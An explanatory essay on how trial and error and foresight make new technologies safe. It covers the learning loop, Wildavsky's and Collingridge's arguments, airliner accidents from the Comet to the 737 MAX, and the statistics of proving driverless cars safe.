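# Learning from Failure and Acting on Foresight: How the Chance to Try Again Shapes the Safety of New Technologies

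## Trial and error, foresight and second attempts

Engineers have two ways of making a new technology safe, iteration and foresight. Iteration means repeatedly using the technology, seeing how it fails, and changing the design or practice before the next attempt. Foresight means identifying a failure and preventing it before it has happened. Almost every technology that people now trust became safe through some mixture of the two.

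The mix of trial and error and foresight depends on how easily people can try again. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft thousands of times a day. A space agency may get one chance in a decade to land a probe on a distant moon. With some technologies, including some that are still only proposals, a bad enough failure might leave nobody able to try again. Since the 1970s, political scientists, sociologists and safety researchers have argued over how far a society can rely on trial and error as the possible errors get larger, and what it could rely on instead.

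### The learning loop

One attempt can improve the next only if people survive the failure, notice it, find the cause, change something, and pass the change on to everyone who needs it. These steps make up the learning loop.

Suppose a small firm makes luggage racks for bicycles. A rack comes off and drops into a customer's back wheel. The customer falls, bruises an elbow and sends an angry email. An engineer examines the broken rack and finds that road vibration had loosened one bolt, so the other carried the whole load until it sheared. The firm switches to a locking nut, posts free nuts to everyone who owns the old rack, and does the same for its child seats, which hang from the same kind of bolt.

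Any of these steps could have gone wrong. The fall could have killed the customer, or a lawsuit could have put the firm out of business. The customer could have thrown the rack away and bought another brand without telling the firm. The engineer could have blamed an overloaded bag, and the firm would have printed a warning label while the bolts went on working loose. The locking nut could have cost more than the firm wanted to pay. And even if the firm learned from the failure, fitting the new nut only to new racks would leave people riding with the old ones no safer.

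Large organisations fail at the same points. According to *On the Edge*, a study that draws on evidence from the nuclear power industry, organisations neglect apparent warnings partly because they have limited resources and partly because of how they allocate them. Schulman (2021), a political scientist who studies the operators of hazardous technology, thinks the problem lies more in getting knowledge to the people who need it. In his reading of major accidents from the Three Mile Island reactor to the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, somebody knew or could have known what was wrong, but the people in a position to act either did not receive the knowledge or disregarded it. He calls these cases "unknown knowns" and thinks they are behind major accidents far more often than hazards nobody could have imagined.

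### An experiment with eggs

Most of the evidence that iteration works comes from the histories of particular technologies, and nobody can rerun those histories without the iteration. Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer (2009), in *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, ran a randomized experiment on a much smaller problem. They gave 28 students 25 minutes to design a vessel that would protect a raw egg from a fall, using simple materials such as pipe cleaners, popsicle sticks and foam. One group got a full carton of eggs and encouragement to try a drop after 5, 10, 15 and 25 minutes. The other group got a single egg for the final test and could not test their designs before then. Everyone then had 15 minutes to build a final version from fresh materials. The experimenters dropped each vessel from one foot, then two, and so on until the egg cracked.

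The vessels of the students who had tested their designs survived falls of 6.1 feet on average, against 3.3 feet for the others. Twelve of the 28 had done an egg drop before, and the averages split like this:

| | Could test | Could not test |
|---|---|---|
| Had done an egg drop before | 8.7 feet | 3.8 feet |
| New to the task | 4.3 feet | 2.8 feet |

So novices given a carton of eggs for testing did about as well as experienced students without one. Testing also seems to have helped experienced students more than novices. Dow and colleagues suggest that experience may teach people how to interpret a failure, but each group had only about six experienced students and the difference in benefit was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so the evidence for this is weak.

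The main result may not hold outside the experiment. Dow and colleagues point out that their students worked alone, for under an hour, on a problem with one clear measure of success, whereas most real design takes teams weeks or months and the goal shifts along the way. They also note that the testing group had often built the same object several times, so some of its advantage may have come from practice at construction. A more important limit for safety is that a broken egg does almost no harm and everyone in the room can see it. The experiment therefore made the first two steps of the learning loop (surviving the failure and noticing it) nearly automatic, and these are the steps that are hard with a reactor or a spacecraft.

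Even so, students did not always learn from their tests. One student braced his egg inside a square wooden frame, and it cracked when dropped from one foot. He added a platform and a parachute but kept the frame. His designs still failed from low heights, and he never worked out that the frame was jabbing the egg. Testing did not make the students adventurous either. Most picked an idea at the start and improved it, and some came to believe that no other design was possible.

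### Which faults iteration removes

Suppose a design has ten hidden, independent faults, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a failure in any one use. The first use succeeds only if none of the faults causes a failure, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The first use therefore has about a 40 percent chance of failing.

Now let the builders remove every fault that causes a failure. A given fault is still present after twenty uses only if it caused no failure in any of them, which has probability 0.95²⁰, about 36 percent. Its chance of spoiling the next use is therefore 0.05 × 0.36, or 1.8 percent, and for all ten faults together the chance of failure is

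1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.95²⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 16.5 percent.

On average the builders have found and removed between six and seven of the ten faults, and they have cut the risk by more than half.

If each fault instead has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a failure, the first use fails with probability 1.00 percent. After twenty uses, the probability that the next one fails is still 0.98 percent. In about four cases out of five, the builders will not have seen any failures by then, so all ten faults will remain.

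Real designs presumably contain both frequent and rare faults. A design with ten of each starts with a failure probability of about 41 percent, of which the rare faults contribute about one percentage point. After a hundred uses, the total has dropped to about 1.2 percent, and the rare faults account for roughly three quarters of it. Iteration removes the frequent faults first, so a technology can improve very fast for a while and then hardly at all. This slowdown is a problem mainly when the rare failures are much worse than the common ones.

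All of this assumes that the builders survive each failure, notice it, diagnose it correctly, and introduce no new faults in their repairs. If they identify the right cause only half the time, the first design's failure probability after twenty uses is about 26 percent, compared with 16.5 percent under perfect diagnosis. If nobody notices the failures, the risk stays at 40 percent indefinitely.

### Where foresight comes from

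To find a rare fault before it causes harm, people need a source of knowledge other than the failure itself. The makers of the bicycle rack had several. An engineer who knows from theory that vibration loosens plain nuts can choose locking nuts without first seeing a rack break. The makers could also have calculated whether a single bolt could carry the full load, and drawn an analogy with motorcycles, whose makers have dealt with a similar problem. Finally, they could have tested a loaded rack on a shaking table for a weekend, which is safer than testing it on a road.

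Analogies and tests are useful only to the extent that what people learn under one set of conditions holds under another. One student in the experiment by Dow and colleagues modeled his egg vessel on the paper cones that Turkish street sellers use for chestnuts, because chestnuts dropped in these cones usually do not crack. He noticed that chestnuts are much harder than eggs. His vessel survived a drop from five feet, a little below the average for his group.

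Foresight also depends heavily on earlier trial and error, often by other people. The engineer has a theory of loose nuts because many nuts have come loose before. This is one reason the debate over whether to rely on trial and error or on prevention is less clear-cut than it first looks.

### Wildavsky against "trial without error"

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) defended trial and error in *Trial Without Error*, a combative letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident. He attacked the demand that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against error. If people may not act until they know how things will turn out, he argued, they cannot do anything new, and the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

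He argues that safety comes from learning over time. The first models are unreliable and their users suffer for it, but later generations benefit. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is, he argues, extremely expensive, because people can always imagine another danger that has to be ruled out. Money spent on this cannot be used to deal with the dangers that do occur. The expense also drives out small enterprises, leaving a few large organisations that all respond to a surprise in the same way, perhaps wrongly. He adds that refusing a new technology also carries risks, since people go on living with whatever it would have replaced.

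Wildavsky framed this as a conflict between two strategies. Anticipation means preventing dangers before they occur. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear, and to learn from them. He said the real question was how to balance the two. In energy policy, for example, he wanted to guard against only the most likely or most serious dangers and keep a variety of energy sources in reserve to cope with any that were missed. By 1988, in his book *Searching for Safety*, he thought the balance should usually favor resilience heavily.

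Wildavsky did allow exceptions. The sociologist James Short, who reviewed the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation where people can predict what is coming and know what to do about it. If either kind of knowledge is weak, he recommended more resilience and less anticipation. In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky set stricter conditions: people must know what will happen, when, how and how much, and must then do what this knowledge indicates.

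### Harm that nobody can recover from

While these exceptions depend on how much people know, the obvious objection to relying on resilience is that some harms may leave nobody able to recover. Take the ten rare faults again, each with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a failure on each use, and suppose that any failure is final. Only a failure would reveal a fault, so builders whose projects survive learn nothing from trial and error, however long they continue. About 18 percent of such projects end within twenty uses, and the other 82 percent reach the twenty-first use with all ten faults in place and the same 1.00 percent risk as at the start.

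Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, granted that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". But they objected that possible disasters are potentially limitless, so a society could exhaust itself guarding against ones that were never going to happen. The size of an imagined disaster therefore cannot by itself justify unlimited spending to prevent it, since somebody can always imagine another.

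It does not rescue the general preference for resilience, though. The hard case combines a possible harm beyond recovery with poor knowledge of how it would come about. By Wildavsky's test of knowledge, people in that position should lean towards resilience. By the test of recovery, resilience is what they cannot count on. (An attempt whose failure would rule out any further attempt is a critical try, the notion at the centre of one argument about advanced AI.)

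Short raised a related concern about the environment, where accumulated damage might be approaching a threshold past which recovery is impossible. He also rejected one of Wildavsky's main arguments, that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving. Short answered that many "new" hazards are old ones that science has only recently discovered, and that public monitoring, a form of anticipation, deserves part of the credit for better health. Another weakness of the argument is that any society that can look back on its improving safety has not yet made an error it could not survive, so its record provides little evidence about such errors. Short also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across a whole society, even though those harmed by an error are often not those who benefit from the trial.

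Foresight seems to work in some industries where the first failure is unacceptable. Schulman describes organisations, among them nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres, that treat certain accidents as events which must never happen. Their staff work backwards from each such accident to the conditions that could lead to it, including excessive temperatures, lost backup equipment and even noise in the control room. They stop operations when they find themselves in those conditions or in any that nobody has analysed, and would rather shut down unnecessarily than continue when they should have stopped. But Schulman stresses that this approach depends on mature technology, well-understood physics and long operating experience, and that it does not extend to organisations developing something new. These conditions are close to Wildavsky's. The operators have good foresight largely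 because earlier operators had many survivable failures.

For a new technology, the more promising approach is to look for small failures. Wildavsky himself wanted people to test the unknown in small steps. In the 1980s, Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse described mixed strategies that begin with strict caution and relax it as small tests provide evidence. This approach works only if a small version of the danger exists and resembles the large one.

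### Collingridge's dilemma

Even when people survive a failure and understand it, they may no longer be able to change anything. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the best-known statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society could control it fairly easily but does not know enough about its effects to choose the right controls. By the time the technology is widely used and its effects are clear, companies, workers and customers depend on it and resist any change. In the learning loop, the time people take to notice a harm and find its cause also makes the harm harder to correct.

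Taken literally, the dilemma would make the control of technological risk impossible, and plainly it is not. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, written about 2016, looks at where societies have managed it. He separates the conditions for knowledge from the conditions for control and finds that the dilemma has been milder in three kinds of case:

- A technology may be new while the way it causes harm is familiar. Regulators can often work out what a new engine or factory will do to the air from the fuels and materials that go into it. They still tend to act late (millions of dirty cars reached the roads before anyone cleaned them up), but they do catch up.
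- Precaution may be part of the system from the beginning, as in nuclear power and civil aviation. Serious accidents are too rare and complex to predict well. Against this, a small number of competent organisations run the systems, engineers can build in several layers of backup, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle.
- The risk may come from scientific research itself. Knowledge is then at its weakest, but public agencies pay for much of the work and can stop it, and the researchers know one another.

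Parson argues that the dilemma is most severe where scientists discover a new mechanism of harm in something already in wide use, as they did with the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. He expects the discovery of a new mechanism to be a better predictor of trouble than the arrival of a new technology. He also considers the dilemma severe where the harm depends mainly on how people choose to use a technology, and where one name covers very different techniques, so that a rule based on that name covers too much or too little. He put artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology in this last group.

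Parson draws only cautious conclusions from the successes he describes. Letting controls lag behind and then catch up works only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime. A few decades with few deaths may be too short a period to judge systems whose accidents are rare and very large. In the research cases, he allows that the experts may have assessed the risks well, or that their assessments may have been closer to ritual and everyone was lucky.

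Parson proposes intervening earlier and on weaker evidence, with controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn more. This trial and error with the rules helps only as long as the technology leaves them time for it. Parson accepts that his proposal would lead to some excessive controls and shift some power from elected bodies to technical experts.

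## Jet airliners: learning from every crash

Airlines have had more practice at learning from failure than almost anyone else. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), jets have made nearly a billion flights since 1959. A crash is a catastrophe for the people on board, but the industry survives it. Investigators usually have wreckage to examine, and what they learn can often be used to fix hundreds of other aircraft of the same type.

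### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the day, so its cabin had to hold about 50 percent more pressure than usual. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the British inquiry into two Comet crashes, the designers knew they were going beyond past experience and tested the cabin beyond what any country's rules required. De Havilland tested to twice the working pressure, while the British standard was for a cabin to hold one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage.

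The designers also knew about metal fatigue, in which repeated loads slowly lengthen a crack. Every flight loads an airliner's cabin this way, because the cabin is pressurized and then depressurized. The designers believed that a cabin undamaged by a double-pressure test would not fail from fatigue in service, and the board that certified the Comet agreed.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights while a committee looked for the cause. The committee could not find it but thought fire the most likely explanation, and de Havilland modified the fleet to guard against fire and every other cause the committee could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March. The changes had not addressed the actual cause, and sixteen days later another Comet fell into the sea near Naples with 21 people on board. The government then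 withdrew the type's certificate.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate repeated flights. If the cabin had been filled with air, the first serious crack would have caused an explosion and destroyed much of the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin would split but stay in one piece. The fuselage had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. According to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, it failed at the corner of an escape-hatch window after another 1,830 simulated flights, for a total of 3,060 against a design target of 10,000. The Elba aircraft had made about 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft about 900.

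Meanwhile the navy was raising the Elba wreckage. Searchers used underwater television cameras for the first time, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, and had brought up about 70 percent of the aircraft by the end of August. In the findings excerpted in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954*, the investigators reasoned that the cabin broke first, in the same basic way as the fuselage tested in the tank, and that the aircraft's other defects played no part. Nobody could salvage the Naples aircraft, and the court would say only that the cause there was possibly the same, as the minister told Parliament in Hansard (1955).

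De Havilland had run its own fatigue test in 1953, and a section of cabin had lasted about 18,000 pressurisations, which looked reassuring. But the engineers had already used the same section for their double-pressure tests, which had slightly stretched the metal around the window corners and so protected it against fatigue. No passenger Comet had gone through so severe an overload, so the result did not apply to the aircraft in service.

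Papers Past's *"Slight" Changes Needed* reports that the government's chief investigator, Sir Arnold Hall, told the inquiry the Comet needed only a thicker skin and some strengthening. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958. The lesson mattered more to the rest of the industry, where manufacturers came to run fatigue tests on airframes they had not already overloaded and to design structures in which one crack would not destroy the aircraft.

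The Comet fleet had flown almost 25,000 hours in total when it stopped flying. At the 2025 rate of 78.3 million flight hours a year, the world's jets fly that much in under three hours.

### How far accident rates have fallen

In 1929 airliners had a fatal accident about once every million miles. John Downer calculates in *Book Review* that the same rate today would mean almost twenty fatal crashes a day. Early jets were much safer but still dangerous by modern standards. Werfelman reports in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, using Boeing's data, that these jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969.

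The latest figures, for 2025, vary by source. The main sources are Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, and the airlines' trade association IATA (2026).

| | What it counts | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Western-built jets carrying over 40 passengers | 3 | 0.09 |
| ICAO | Scheduled flights by aircraft over 5.7 tonnes | 4 | 0.11 |
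| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops of at least 5.7 tonnes | 8 | 0.21 |

Airbus and Boeing both leave out the worst accident of the year, the crash of Air India Flight 171 in June, because investigators had not yet determined its cause. Adding it would raise the Airbus figure to 0.11. Either way, the rate for jets is now roughly three hundred times lower than in 1959, and it is still falling. According to Boeing, the fatal accident rate for 2016 to 2025 was 60 percent lower than in the previous decade. IATA, which includes turboprops, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021 to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012 to 2016.

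Deaths vary more from year to year. ICAO counted 296 in 2024 and 387 in 2025, even though fatal accidents fell from ten to four. A single crash accounted for 260 of the 2025 deaths. Once the common causes of crashes are gone, one rare event can account for most of a year's deaths.

### Why tests could not have done it

Downer (2024) argues in *Rational Accidents* that nobody should be able to build a machine as reliable as a jet airliner and know in advance that it is that reliable. Jet airliners evidently are that reliable, and the book starts from this puzzle.

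Downer's MIT Press essay, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, sets out the first half of the argument. If engineers want a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, their tests and models must capture everything that could plausibly go wrong in that time, including odd weather, slow corrosion and strange combinations of inputs. To get to one failure in 100,000 hours, they must also capture events that are ten times as rare. Each further step makes it more likely that they have missed something important, because tests and models always simplify and nobody can be sure which details are safe to leave out. Downer calls this the "march of nines", after the nine that is added when reliability rises from 99.99 to 99.999 percent.

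The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires safety-critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Boeing counts 1,969 million hours flown by all jets since 1959, about twice that number. At today's traffic, the world fleet would need nearly thirteen years to fly a billion hours, so no manufacturer can test for that failure rate before delivering the first aircraft.

So engineers calculate it, mostly from redundancy, meaning backups that can take over when a part fails. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that if a part has a 0.0001 chance of failing in some period, the chance that it and an identical backup both fail is 0.0001², or one in a hundred million. This holds only if the failures are independent. If even one failure in a hundred comes from something that disables both parts at once, the chance of losing both is about 0.0001 × 0.01, or one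 in a million, a hundred times higher.

Downer's examples show how easily a common cause can escape notice. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash, and all four engines stopped. The industry had thought a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three hydraulic systems. The designers had considered the loss of all three practically impossible.

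Downer calls an accident "rational" when it follows from a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong. The Comet's designers had such a belief about the double-pressure test. In a more recent case, Boeing had calculated that a lithium-ion battery on its 787 would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total.

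In Downer's account, the industry closed the gap by learning from its failures over several decades. Airlines fly enough to expose rare faults. Investigators examine each failure for what the tests and models had not revealed, and manufacturers and airlines have to be willing to accept findings of fault. Manufacturers also change their designs slowly, which is the part outsiders most often overlook. They delay or give up attractive new materials and layouts because they can learn little about a very different design from experience with an old one. A regulator can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but it cannot define the exact boundary between them, so much depends on the manufacturer's own judgement.

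Crashes eventually become too rare for airlines to learn much from them. In his LSE site review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, Downer describes how airlines turned to near misses, events that only chance kept from becoming accidents.

Concorde offers a rough check on this. It had experienced manufacturers and demanding regulators, but its design was radical and it made only about 90,000 flights in 27 years. Its one fatal crash, in 2000, gives a rate of about 11 fatal crashes per million flights. One crash is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but this one is higher than the rate for ordinary jets, as Downer would expect.

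If he is right, airliners are a poor precedent for any technology said to be as reliable without comparable experience behind it. His main example is the nuclear reactor.

### Better aircraft, better crews or better regulators?

One objection is that people may simply have got better at designing, flying and regulating aircraft. LSE's *Why flying is safer than ever and what we can learn from it* (2018) attributes the American safety record to a handful of good approaches to management and design. Airbus credits regulation, safety culture and training as well as technology.

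The best numbers for this view come from comparing generations of aircraft. Over the past ten years, Airbus counts 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights for third-generation jets, which have electronic cockpit displays, and 0.04 for fourth-generation jets, which are fly-by-wire. In a fly-by-wire jet, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and keep the aircraft within safe limits. On its *Accident Rates* page, Airbus says the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91 percent lower for the fourth generation than for the third. It also says that better navigation and terrain warnings helped to cut the rate of fatal crashes into the ground by 87 percent between the second and third generations. Airbus has a commercial interest here, since its own aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Newer aircraft may also go disproportionately to well-run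 airlines, and a simple comparison of generations cannot separate the effect of the aircraft from that of the airline.

Differences between regions are stronger evidence that safety depends on more than aircraft design. IATA's five-year average accident rate for jets, including non-fatal accidents, is 5.37 per million flights for African airlines, 1.21 for North American airlines and 0.14 for North Asian airlines. These airlines buy largely from the same few manufacturers, so differences in training, maintenance, airports and oversight must explain much of the gap, although the age of the aircraft may also contribute.

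So the objection is right about the overall record, and the fall in total accident rates is weak evidence for Downer. But his claim is about how anyone could know beforehand that accidents in which the aircraft itself fails would be this rare, and better pilots do not explain that.

Many of the improvements also came from crashes. American regulators made ground-proximity warnings compulsory after a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974. Airlines began training crews to question their captains after accidents such as the one at Portland, Oregon, in 1978, when a DC-8 ran out of fuel while its crew worked on a landing-gear problem. Safety gains credited to training and regulation were therefore often an indirect result of learning from crashes.

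Fly-by-wire is the hardest case for Downer to explain, because it was a large change and it seems to have made flying safer. But military aircraft had used it for years before Airbus put it in the A320, and the A320 still had three fatal crashes in its first four years. After the third, near Strasbourg in 1992, investigators thought the crew had probably entered a descent angle while the autopilot was set to treat the number as a rate of descent, which was much steeper. Airbus changed the display so that pilots could tell the two apart. Large innovations can evidently succeed, but this one still required learning from its own accidents.

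The loop is also less thorough than its reputation. IATA found that states had completed only 63 percent of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023, and only 19 percent in Africa. Without a report, other airlines may never learn the cause. Even after a cause is published, the same failure can happen again, as it did with the DC-10.

### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off over Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above collapsed part of the floor, jamming or cutting several of the control cables that ran through it. The captain landed in Detroit using the engines and the controls he had left, and all 67 people on board survived.

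The door opened outwards, so the pressure inside pushed against its latches throughout the flight. A baggage handler could force the locking handle shut when the latches had not fully closed, which also turned off the cockpit warning light. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, understood this within weeks. It recommended a lock that would close only when the latches were fastened, and vents between the cabin and the hold so that losing a door would not make the cabin floor collapse.

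Up to this point the loop had worked well. Everyone had survived, the cause was clear and investigators had proposed a remedy. FAA staff then prepared an airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must obey. But the president of the Douglas division, which built the DC-10, assured the agency's head, John Shaffer, that the company would deal with the door itself, and Shaffer accepted this instead of issuing the directive. Douglas sent airlines service bulletins recommending changes to the lock, but nobody required them to install the vents.

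Two weeks after Windsor, Dan Applegate, a senior engineer, wrote to his managers at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage and its doors. He pointed out that a door had already blown open in a ground test in 1970 and that the floor had collapsed. He thought doors would inevitably come open in service over the next twenty years and expected that this would usually destroy the aircraft. His managers did not dispute the engineering, but they worried that Convair would have to pay for the changes if it raised the matter, and they did not pass the warning on. This was one of Schulman's "unknown knowns", except that here the people with the knowledge had a financial reason to withhold it.

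On 3 March 1974, the same type of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 shortly after it left Paris. The floor collapsed onto the control cables, and all 346 people on board died. The Windsor accident had been a precursor, an earlier and less harmful event with the same cause. The French inquiry concluded that it had already exposed the risks and that no effective correction had followed. The FAA made the full set of changes compulsory only after the Paris crash.

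A directive in 1972 might not have saved this aircraft, because its factory records already listed the door changes as complete, although workers had never fitted an essential support plate. But a compulsory fix would have given the regulator a reason to check the work. The safety board had also asked for vents in the floor twenty months before the crash, and these would probably have kept the aircraft controllable even with a badly closed door.

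### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew realise that they should switch off the motor moving the tail, and they landed safely. The crew did not write down everything that had happened, and the next morning the same aircraft took off with a different crew and crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

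This time the FAA did issue an order, nine days after the crash. It required airlines to tell pilots how to recognise the problem and to follow an existing procedure for switching off the motor. It did not require a software change, because Boeing had not yet produced one, and the only other way to remove the hazard was to ground the aircraft.

In December the FAA estimated that if nobody corrected the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It assumed around 4,800 aircraft and a life of around 45 years. A committee of Congress made the estimate public a year later. Officials let the fleet keep flying because they expected the pilots' procedure to contain the risk during the months Boeing needed to finish its new software.

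Fifteen crashes in 45 years is one every three years. At that rate the chance of a crash in the next four and a half months was about 12 percent. With fewer than 400 aircraft in service the chance implied by the estimate was much lower still, so a short delay could look tolerable. But the estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle the malfunction correctly. If only 90 did, the same method would have predicted about 150 crashes. When the FAA made its estimate, two crews were known to have faced the malfunction. One had coped, with a third pilot's help, and the other had not. (Neither had read the new instructions, so the comparison is a little unfair to the FAA.)

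On 10 March 2019 a 737 MAX of Ethiopian Airlines crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Its pilots knew the procedure and switched off the motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the manual wheel that should have replaced it. They eventually switched the motor back on. The FAA grounded the fleet three days after the crash, when most other regulators had already acted. Boeing's fix compared both sensors and limited how often and how strongly the software could act. The aircraft did not carry passengers in the United States again until December 2020.

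This case only partly resembles the DC-10. Douglas had a remedy in 1972 and the FAA chose not to enforce it, whereas in 2018 the engineering remedy was still months away. In both cases, people in authority knew a specific fault could bring down another aircraft, but did not require anyone to fix it or to stop flying until it was fixed.

### The door plug

Minutes after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 left Portland on 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of its side. The panel, a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. The seats beside it happened to be empty, and nobody died. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day.

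Downer wrote his essay before investigators had established the cause, but early reports pointed to missing bolts. Such an ordinary mistake worried him. He argued that when a manufacturer is to blame for a jetliner's failure, the cause has nearly always been something obscure that its tests and models missed. Forgotten bolts suggested to him that the company was losing the habits that had made its aircraft so reliable.

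The safety board's findings of June 2025 confirmed the suspicion about the bolts. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody made the required record of the removal or put back the four bolts that secured the plug. The plug then moved upwards over roughly 150 flights until it came free. The board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also blamed the FAA for not making Boeing correct repeated breaches of the same removal process. The FAA had again failed to enforce a correction, this time to a known problem with how the factory worked.

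The findings do not settle Downer's larger claim that Boeing has declined. He warns against concluding much from a small sample, and avoidable failures are older than he implies. For example, in 1972 an engineer could already explain in a memo why the DC-10's door was failing.

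## Driverless cars: how much a clean safety record proves

Airliners carried passengers for decades before their record could show how reliable they had become. Makers of driverless cars want to show reliability much sooner. Their main evidence is a track record, meaning the outcomes of past use, such as how many people were hurt over how many million miles. How much it proves depends partly on these numbers and partly on whether the cars on the road today are still the same as those that produced the record.

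### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same unknown chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p makes a clean record unlikely, and statisticians usually rule out any value that would produce one less than 5 percent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

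Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. For a machine that has completed 300 such trials, the limit is about 1 percent.

The limit means that a machine with a failure rate above 3/n would produce so clean a record less than one time in twenty. People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that the machine is at least this safe. The actual rate may be far lower than the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. The builders with ten rare faults had a 1 percent risk on each use, but after twenty clean uses they could claim only that the risk was below about 15 percent.

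### How many miles would be enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, treated each mile of driving as a trial. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously.

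That is the best case, and the same method gives about 435 million miles if one person dies along the way and about 580 million if two do. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were safer than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate was 20 percent lower, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles. If it was 5 percent lower, the test would take 215 billion.

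Safety is easier to demonstrate for injuries than for deaths because injuries are about seventy times as common. A fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, and could demonstrate a 20 percent improvement in 161 million miles. So a record can be long enough to settle the question about injuries but far too short to settle the one about deaths.

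Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. They wanted simulations, pilot schemes and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. In the commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But only a company that has already deployed its cars would have 10,000 on the road. A regulator who insists on proof first may therefore never get it, which is the problem Wildavsky saw in "trial without error".

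### What people believed beforehand

The rule of three ignores anything people knew before the trials began. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace took the other approach and started from a prior, a set of beliefs about p held before seeing any evidence. He assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After n successes and no failures, each value counts in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability it gave to what happened. The chance of failure on the next trial is the weighted average of p:

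∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

After 300 clean trials, this estimate is 1 in 302, about a third of the 1 in 100 given by the rule of three. The two figures are consistent because the rule of three gives an upper limit, while this estimate is an average.

With no trials at all, though, Laplace's rule gives a chance of failure of one half, and nobody believes that an untested car has an even chance of killing someone in its first mile. Another common prior, due to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. From the same data, it gives a chance of 1/(2n + 2), roughly half of Laplace's when n is large.

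An example closer to cars shows when the prior matters. Suppose a new car is either good, with one death per 100 million miles, or bad, with ten. The table gives an assessor's confidence that the car is good after it has driven a given distance without a death.

| Confidence before driving | After 10 million miles | After 50 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 91% |
| 50% | 71% | 99% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% |

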